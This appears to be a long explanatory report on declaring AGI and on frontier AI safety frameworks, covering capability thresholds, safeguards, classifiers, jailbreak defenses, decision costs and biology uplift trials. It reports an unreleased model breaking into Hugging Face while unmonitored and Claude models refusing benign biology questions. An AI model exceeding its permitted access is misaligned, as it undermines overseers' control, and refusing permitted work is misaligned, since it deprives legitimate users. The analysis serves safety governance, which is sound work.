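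Chen and colleagues' argument is weakest on consistency. As another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out, they start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They later dismiss the demand for a body as human-centered bias, although their own definition is also human-centered. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly argues that they switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. If a panel wrote down its definition before looking at the evidence, someone would notice a shift like this.

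### Brockman's remark about Astra

Greg Brockman's statement in September was more hedged than the headlines suggested. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack that he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" but called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

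Others were less cautious, whether they accepted or doubted that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to Information Age. Altman said shortly before the launch that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and called the term irrelevant marketing. Brockman had cited Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence, but Toby Walsh, the Australian AI researcher, said that test covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems efficiently. Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, thought nobody could make the judgment without a more stable definition of AGI.

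Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, tried Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he told Musser that the model did only what he could do on his own, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. That is a demanding standard, since most people couldn't do everything Goertzel can.

### What people are disagreeing about

These disputes mix disagreements about definitions, evidence and uneven ability. A panel needs to separate these disagreements because more testing would settle only some of them.

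Some people mean different things by AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. No experiment could settle this disagreement, so the only remedy is to say which definition the verdict uses.

Other disagreements are about what the evidence shows. Quattrociocchi and colleagues suspect that models get high scores by matching patterns and would do much worse on unfamiliar problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts a related point made in 2019 by François Chollet, who created the first ARC test. He argued that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence on its own, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Researchers can investigate this by testing models on private tasks and under changed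 conditions. Over time, new tests and ordinary use also help, because they keep producing results that neither side chose.

The hardest disagreements concern uneven ability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. Two judges who accept the same definition and scores may still weigh such failures differently. Walsh counts Astra's failure at a trivial task as evidence against the claim. Chen and colleagues would answer that people make silly mistakes too. Both have a point. People do have blind spots, but an employer does not expect to check a mathematician's counting. Fixing a minimum score for every category in advance would settle these disagreements.

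### Choosing judges and recording dissent

Almost everyone who first commented on Astra had something at stake. Brockman's company sells it, and Huang's company is a major partner of OpenAI. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions of AGI come from the same companies, which ties each definition to what that company's best model can do. Critics who have spent years predicting that language models will fail also have reputations to protect.

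A ladder's author could appoint perhaps nine judges, none of whom works for a developer or owns a large share in one. Some should be psychologists who know how to test people, some should know how AI evaluations go wrong, and some should do the kinds of work the ladder covers. Well-known enthusiasts and skeptics could submit evidence but not vote. The author should name the panel before anyone knows which system it will assess, because afterwards people can easily guess how a given expert will vote.

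This panel has a broader job than the independent auditor that Burnell and colleagues propose. It must also decide whether the results meet the level's description, and in particular whether a weak score in one faculty matters.

The panel should publish its vote and ask each dissenter what would change their mind. Readers learn much more from "seven to two, with both dissenters citing long-term memory" than from an announcement that AGI has arrived, and researchers learn what to test next. A dissenter who objects to the definition should say so separately, because no later result will change that judge's mind.

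### Declaring afterwards or fixing the rules first

Some forecasting questions already fix the rules first. Metaculus, a site where people predict future events, opened one in 2020 on when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. To resolve it, a single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to unmask it and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text.
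- It assembles a complicated scale-model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment.
- It scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems of job-interview difficulty on the first attempt.

Neither Brockman's remark nor the comment in *Nature* could resolve this question, and forecasters know what would. Jones and Bergen's result does not meet the first condition, because their conversations were text only and lasted at most 15 minutes. The model car requirement is stranger, because Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of AGI. A system could reach the top of their ladder while the question stayed open because no good robot hand was available. The rules also leave some room for judgment, since the site's staff must decide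 whether a particular Turing test was well designed.

The Turing test shows the danger of fixing criteria early. A panel bound by Turing's rules would have had to declare in 2025 that a machine had equaled human intelligence, based on conversations that were mostly small talk. Turing seems to have expected interrogators to ask about chess and mathematics. But by the time machines could pass the test, they were so good at these subjects that not knowing an answer had become a sign of being human. Nobody in 1950 could have been expected to write a rule that accounted for this.

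Waiting would have avoided that mistake, but it does not bring agreement by itself. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and three years later people were still arguing about much the same thing with newer models. More evidence could not settle the argument, because much of the disagreement was about definitions. Judging only in retrospect also lets each side choose its standard after seeing the results. According to Musser, the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance to keep the two apart, while AI companies now try to erase it.

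The Astra dispute suggests a way to combine the two approaches. If a panel had adopted the rule "above the human median on all ten faculties" before September 2026, Brockman's critics could have asked him for the ten scores. But a verdict in launch week would still have been too early, because nobody outside OpenAI had used the model for long.

A ladder's author should fix the criteria and the panel of judges in advance, have testers collect evidence when a system is released, and let the panel decide about a year later. The panel should decide separately whether the system met the criteria and whether the criteria still measure what their authors intended. For the Turing test, the panel would find that GPT-4.5 met the criteria when given a persona, and would probably find that the test no longer measures what Turing intended. When criteria no longer measure what was intended, the panel should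 leave the result in the record and write a new criterion that applies only to later systems.

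## Turning a feared harm into a threshold with required actions

The author of a trigger starts from a harm, works back to something a tester can observe, and then decides what the company must do. There are five steps:

1. Name the harm and the people who would cause it.
2. Find the least capability that would enable them to cause it.
3. Choose evidence of that capability that testers can collect.
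4. Attach the safeguards that the company must then have in place.
5. Name who decides whether the trigger has fired and whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Harm, capability and evidence

"Misuse of biology" is too broad to derive a threshold from, so whoever sets the threshold needs to say how large the harm is. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure for misuse is much lower, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

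OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that pass five tests. There must be a plausible path from AI to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Nuclear weapons would easily pass the severity test, but OpenAI lists them only as a subject for research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. A company's thresholds may therefore omit a severe harm because the company cannot measure it.

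The choice of actor matters as much as the choice of harm, because a model that adds nothing to a specialist's knowledge may still give a beginner most of what they need to cause that harm.

To find the lowest level of capability that is dangerous, the author needs a *risk model*, which describes how an AI system's capabilities could lead to the harm. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release. For each stage, the author can ask what stops the chosen actor today and what help would remove that obstacle. A threshold that requires the model to complete every stage alone would be triggered too late, because some people need help with only one. But a threshold that is triggered when a model can explain textbook biology would cover nearly every model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn that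 companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is. They think this can make thresholds too strict, since other obstacles may still prevent the harm.

The next step is to choose evidence. OpenAI uses automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. These scores inform the decision but do not settle it, and OpenAI can follow the tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. It runs the automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals.

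In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This lets staff use better evidence as it appears, but it gives up the protection of a pass mark fixed before anyone has seen the results.

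### Safeguards and the people who decide

Safeguards should block the particular paths in the risk model. For each path that is plausible in a planned release, OpenAI chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a minimum standard for it. Against malicious users, it expects to rely on one or more of three claims:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists attempts to get around its refusals.
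- Monitors catch users who do get help before they can do unacceptable harm.
- Only people who can be trusted with the capability have access to it.

OpenAI has a separate set of claims for a model that might cause harm on its own, for example that the model cannot carry out the task alone or that human and AI overseers would stop it.

A numerical target makes a safeguard easier to check. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to computing costs. But OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a company applies a safeguard only to models it judges capable enough to need it, a model it underestimates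 will run without that safeguard.

The last step is to name the decision-makers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide together and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

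At both companies, someone with a strong commercial interest in release usually makes the first binding decision. Independent oversight depends on the board getting the evidence early enough to overrule that decision.

### Thresholds on risk, capability and computing power

A company could set a limit directly on risk, as many other industries do, instead of looking for a dangerous capability. It could also base the threshold on training compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues compare capability, risk and compute thresholds in a GovAI paper.

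| | Risk | Capability | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold limits | likelihood and severity of harm | what a model can do | operations used in training |
| Example | one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, in US aviation | a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU's AI Act |
| Main strength | concerns the harm itself | easier to assess than risk | easy to measure and to forecast before training |
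| Main weakness | estimates for AI are unreliable | leaves out attackers' numbers and motives, and society's defenses | a very rough guide to danger |
| Recommended use | help to set capability thresholds | main trigger for safeguards | first filter for closer scrutiny |

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best kind of threshold in principle. A company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same standard. Otherwise, it may accept far more danger in one domain than in another without noticing. Setting the limit before a product is ready also makes it harder for the company to decide that whatever risk the product poses must be acceptable. And a limit on risk leaves companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

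A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, and why this is difficult in practice. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a successful attack, and expects 20 groups a year to attempt one. The model reaches the limit if, without safeguards, it raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 200,000. If it raises each group's chance by 1 in 1,000, it adds about 0.02 successful attacks a year, which is 200 times the limit. Safeguards would then have to stop all but 1 in 200 of those attacks.

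No practical experiment could detect a change of 1 in 200,000 in anyone's chance of success. The number of groups is also a guess. If there are 200 groups instead of 20, safeguards have to stop all but 1 in 2,000 of the added attacks. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might attack, so neither has all the information needed for the estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from. A company that wants to release a model can also choose favorable assumptions and produce a low estimate that looks rigorous.

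Whoever sets a limit also has to say which risks it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If an AI company divided biological risk into five scenarios and allowed each one the full limit, it would accept up to five times the risk it intended.

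For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This seems right as long as risk estimates remain so poor. A company can still use even a rough estimate to find which assumption matters most, without basing a release decision on the result.

Industry has mostly adopted only the last part of this advice. Stelling and colleagues report that a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, included both capability and risk thresholds among the components of a safety framework. But they examined twelve companies' frameworks and found none that stated how likely a severe harm must be for the company to consider it unacceptable. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a capability threshold is too high.

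### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons is an example of what the five steps can produce. It applies to a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

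This wording identifies the harm and the actor fairly well. It covers existing kinds of weapon, people who are neither experts nor complete beginners, and the whole path from acquiring a weapon to using it. But "significantly" is vague. If a trial found that a model raised the share of participants who finished a laboratory task from 10% to 15%, careful readers could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

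For models at this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it first activated in May 2025 as a precaution. They include:

- classifiers, which are separate AI filters, at least as robust as the first version that Anthropic used for this purpose;
- access controls for trusted users whom it exempts from those filters;
- continuing searches for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, through expert attacks, rewards for outsiders who find them, and intelligence about real attackers;
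- security controls against theft of the model.

The choice of actor explains the emphasis on jailbreaks. Anthropic's main fear here is that large numbers of people will gain access to an unguarded model, and it thinks a jailbreak that works on almost any request is more likely than theft to cause this. In May 2025 it used this reasoning to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security must withstand.

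Anthropic recommends stronger security when the actor is more dangerous. It has another threshold for *novel* weapons, where the actor is a well-funded team and the model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Because such a team might well try to steal the model, Anthropic recommends that the industry meet this threshold with security roughly at SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organization RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, so its own minimum commitment on security stays the same.

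OpenAI's High threshold covers nearly the same danger. It applies to a model that gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could have given them. Read literally, this threshold could apply earlier than Anthropic's, because the novice only has to create the threat, not use it. OpenAI requires strong security controls for a High model, as well as safeguards against misuse before release.

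At the Critical level, a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin reported that in August 2026, with GPT-6 Astra possibly at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework.

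Google DeepMind has a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 of its framework described the relevant help in some detail, including "dual-use scientific protocols". Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers instead to "uplift in reference scenarios". Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives someone. Outsiders can't apply this test without knowing the scenarios. The framework also describes what measures against misuse "may include", which leaves the required action open. Google DeepMind is more specific about security, citing RAND's levels and giving reasons for its choices.

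The three companies also differ in what they compare a model with, which could decide whether a trigger fires. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with what is "widely available", according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic states no baseline for non-novel weapons, although its threshold for novel weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

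Suppose several companies release models that can help a novice make a weapon, and none of the models has good safeguards. Another such model gives much more help than the tools of 2021 did, so it crosses a threshold with that baseline, but it may not cross one with a moving baseline because it may add little to the help already available. Koessler and colleagues warn that if estimates take expected competitors into account, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

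The Frontier Model Forum, cited by Stelling and colleagues, has raised the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows for this in its choice of safeguards rather than in its biological threshold. It may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. But it must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. This is better than adjusting the threshold, because the company still has to admit that its model is dangerous before it can argue that competition justifies weaker safeguards.

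### A list of controls or an argument that risk is low

A policy can require specific controls, such as encryption and filters, or it can require the company to argue convincingly that the remaining risk is low. Anthropic has moved from the first approach toward the second. Early versions of its policy attached specific controls to each AI Safety Level. Anthropic still uses those levels to describe its current protections, but it found a list of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities. For those, it prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

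For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, the company would argue that using its products or stealing its model will not make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against opportunistic theft, as well as restrictions or rapid detection of misuse, with strong evidence that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat them. But a company could keep the risk low in another way.

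A list of required safeguards can become outdated. A company might install every filter on a list written in 2023 and still be open to a jailbreak invented in 2026, or spend money on a control that is no longer useful. If the company instead has to argue that its safeguards are adequate, it must consider whether they work together against current attacks.

The objection is that arguments are much harder to check. An auditor can quickly establish whether a company requires two forms of identification at login, but deciding whether users are "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe takes judgment, and the company making that judgment usually wants to release the model. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Koessler and colleagues see a similar problem with risk thresholds, because regulators would need a lot of expertise to check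 each company's estimates and might have to produce their own.

Anthropic replies that outsiders should judge the arguments. It would prefer third parties with authority over all the leading developers to decide who must make such an argument and whether it is adequate. Until such third parties exist, auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary agreements. This would answer much of the objection, but most of this system does not exist yet. Anthropic's own policy requires a full external review only in certain cases. One is when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but the policy does not give them a veto.

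A company can use different methods for different problems. Lists work well in fields with many established solutions, such as computer security. OpenAI requires certain security practices for every High model, including strong login protection and strict limits on access. For misuse, it gives examples of safeguards but says they are not a definitive checklist. A sensible rule for the chemical and biological threshold would combine a short list of mandatory controls with an argument, reviewed by outsiders, that these and any further controls are enough.

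### How well twelve frameworks link thresholds to actions

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured the extent of companies' commitments by scoring the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each one from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored each part first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

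Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without inventing new methods.

The criteria that link thresholds to actions produced these results:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other results |
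|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in words | 50%: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Google DeepMind 25% |
| Required strength of misuse safeguards, in words | 75%: OpenAI | Anthropic 50%, Meta 10% |
| Required strength of misuse safeguards, in numbers | 10% or below | no company gives a measurable standard |
| Reasons why the safeguards at each threshold keep risk acceptable | 50%: Google DeepMind | six companies at 10% or below |
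| Clear duty to halt if safeguards are inadequate | 50%: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI | the other eight at 25% or below |
| Procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 75%: six companies | xAI and Cohere 10% |

Companies did best at describing how they will make a decision and much worse at specifying what the decision must be. No framework contained a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Even the four companies that did best on halting kept some discretion. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

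Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, not what they did, and a company could earn a good score for a clear threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the 2026 version, which would probably score lower on halting because Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause on its own.

The criteria also reward firm promises made in advance, an approach Anthropic has partly abandoned as too rigid. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a company that is still learning how to manage these risks. But outsiders need to be able to tell whether a company has kept its promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that promises to halt at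 a stated threshold risks a clearer violation than one that says it may consider halting, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their triggers vague unless regulators also set a minimum for what a trigger must contain.

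## Weighing false alarms against missed crossings

Even with a clearly worded trigger, a company has to decide how sure it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before acting. It could wait for proof or act on a slight suspicion. The right standard depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed crossing.

### A rule for when to act

Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. If a company adds safeguards to a harmless model, the false alarm causes a loss of *C*. If it leaves a dangerous model unguarded, the missed crossing causes a loss of *L*. For now, suppose that correct decisions cause no loss.

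| | Capability absent | Capability present |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | *C* | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | *L* |

The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the effort is wasted only if the capability is absent. The expected cost of waiting is *pL*. Acting is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The probability at which the company should act depends only on how many times worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the company should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until the probability exceeds 50%.

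Suppose testers put the probability that a model has a given capability at 20%. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 99, adding safeguards has an expected harm of 0.8 and waiting has an expected harm of 19.8, so the company should add the safeguards. A panel deciding whether the same capability earns the model a level on a ladder should not award the level, even if it agrees with the 20% estimate. If wrongly awarding the level and wrongly withholding it are equally bad, the panel needs a probability above 50%. It may want a higher one, because it can backdate a late award but would have to retract a premature one. If a wrong award were three times as bad as a wrong delay, the panel would need more than 75%.

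A company that follows this rule will raise many false alarms. If it adds safeguards to ten models, each with a 20% chance of being dangerous, it should expect about eight of them to be harmless. That number alone does not mean the trigger is too sensitive.

### Where the rule needs adjusting

#### Disputed costs

Nobody knows *L*, and informed people disagree widely about it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

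A rough calculation shows how much this matters. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks, the median forecast of outbreak risk about doubled. The calculation assumes that a missed crossing doubles the risk, an outbreak costs $1 trillion, and unnecessary safeguards cost the industry $100 million a year. The $100 million figure is invented, and so is the assumption that every forecaster would double their own estimate.

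| Forecast of yearly outbreak risk | Expected yearly loss if AI doubles it | Add safeguards when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $50 million | 67% |
| 0.3% | $3 billion | 3% |
| 1% | $10 billion | 1% |

If the threshold for acting is a probability of 20%, someone who accepts the lowest forecast would wait, and people who accept the other two would act. They might agree about every test result, so more tests of the model would not settle the disagreement. A company could make the disagreement visible by publishing the probability at which it acts and the costs it assumed.

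#### Imperfect safeguards

The simple rule also assumes that safeguards work perfectly and cost nothing when the company really needs them. In practice, a company pays for them whether or not the model is dangerous, and they stop only some of the harm. Let *K* be the cost of the safeguards, *H* the harm from an unguarded dangerous model, and *e* the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent. The company should then act when

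*p* > *K* / (*eH*).

If safeguards cost 1 and the harm is 100, perfect safeguards give the same break-even probability as before, 1%. The net loss from a missed crossing is still 99, because the company that waits saves 1 on safeguards. If the safeguards stop half the harm, the break-even probability rises to 2%. If they stop only a twentieth, it rises to 20%, and evidence that puts the probability of a crossing at 20% is no longer clearly enough to justify them.

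Other companies also affect *e*, because a filter on one model prevents little harm if the person it blocks can get the same help from another. A company with weak safeguards still expects just as much harm from a dangerous model, so it has more reason to find better safeguards or to restrict the model.

#### Repeated decisions

Companies face this decision with every new model, and judging each model separately can lead to a bad result overall. Suppose a company releases ten models in a row, each with a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. Under the simple rule, it waits every time. Its expected loss over the series is about 8.9, slightly less than the 9.9 it would expect to waste by paying for new safeguards each time. But building the safeguards may account for most of the cost, and the company can reuse them. If it can protect all ten models for a total of 2, it should build the safeguards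 at the start, even though no single model would justify them.

Repetition also gives a company chances to correct its mistakes. In a post by one of the researchers behind a large biology trial, METR (2026) argues that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later study shows they are too weak, provided it has kept the weights private. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a company can't take back copies of weights it has published, so *L* covers all the harm they may ever cause.

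### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the older protections only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, which has much the same effect as requiring stronger protections even when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is low.

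Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not extend the precaution to Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, and it ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 protections on Opus 4.

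The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked users' requests and the model's answers in real time and could block either. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on AI-written examples of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable uses. It designed them to catch long, repeated help with making a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. Slower monitoring systems checked conversations afterwards. Anthropic planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak.

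Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorize access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, giving Anthropic more time to notice.

Anthropic had decided to prepare these protections soon after releasing Sonnet 3.7. It wanted them ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. It said it might remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but in its current policy it promises to maintain or improve them. A temporary precaution can last a long time if nobody can produce the evidence to end it, so a company should estimate *C* over years rather than the few months until the next test.

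### What the protections cost

Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only "moderate" computing costs. In February 2026, it wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at "reasonable costs" to its operations. It gave no total either time.

The classifiers also took up staff time. Holden Karnofsky, who according to Williams and Freund led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, has said that many departments had to help. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints and exemption requests, and partners who offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

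The safeguards sometimes blocked users' legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that this would happen and offered vetted organizations exemptions from some of the blocking. Experience with later Claude models suggests that the problem was substantial. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes one model refusing test questions about the structure of DNA and a basic term in sequence analysis, in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

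The same researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and four leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, a question about a method used in diagnosing infections. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and all the others answered. Quick graded the best two open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. The test used one question and one grader, so it can't measure how often Claude refuses such requests, but it shows that a user whom Anthropic blocks may be able to get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents. If that also holds for dangerous questions, Anthropic's safeguards prevent less harm than they would if every company had them.

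*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on the model by about 85% in August 2026. It continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic judged correctly, the blocks it removed had done more harm than good. A company can therefore be right to switch on its safeguards even when most of the burden falls on people who pose no danger. It can reduce that burden by making the safeguards more accurate, without changing the threshold that triggers them.

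There is also some evidence of benefits. Gounder (2026) reports in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. Five cases can't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented, if any. In addition, the users were scientists, whereas the ASL-3 threshold concerns people with only basic technical training.

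### A trial in the grey zone

In the *grey zone*, the evidence cannot show whether the risk from a model is low or high. Biology has been in this zone since at least May 2025, and the best attempt to resolve the uncertainty was a large laboratory trial run by the nonprofit Active Site.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic (including Claude Opus 4), Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered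 their main measure in advance, and the judges did not know which group each sample came from.

Their main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five people (6.6%) did so in the internet group and four (5.2%) in the AI group, so AI made no significant difference. Other results were more favorable to AI:

- The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, just short of statistical significance.
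- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI did harm, to 2.62 times.

The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

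If the uncertainty in that range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success at a typical task. If a doubling counts as "significant" help, a company that acts at a 1% chance would be right to keep its safeguards on after this trial, and a panel that needs more than 50% would also be right not to declare that AI significantly helps novices.

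Success in this laboratory also doesn't show that someone could make a weapon. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. On the other hand, many participants used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study run entirely on computers, found a much larger benefit from AI. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, according to *From Protocol to Pipette*, a March 2026 comparison of the two studies. The computer study used eight sets of biology tests. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 with a technical background did the tasks that required programming. The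 first group is very small, but a fourfold difference is hard to dismiss. AI seems to help novices far more with answering questions than with doing the work by hand.

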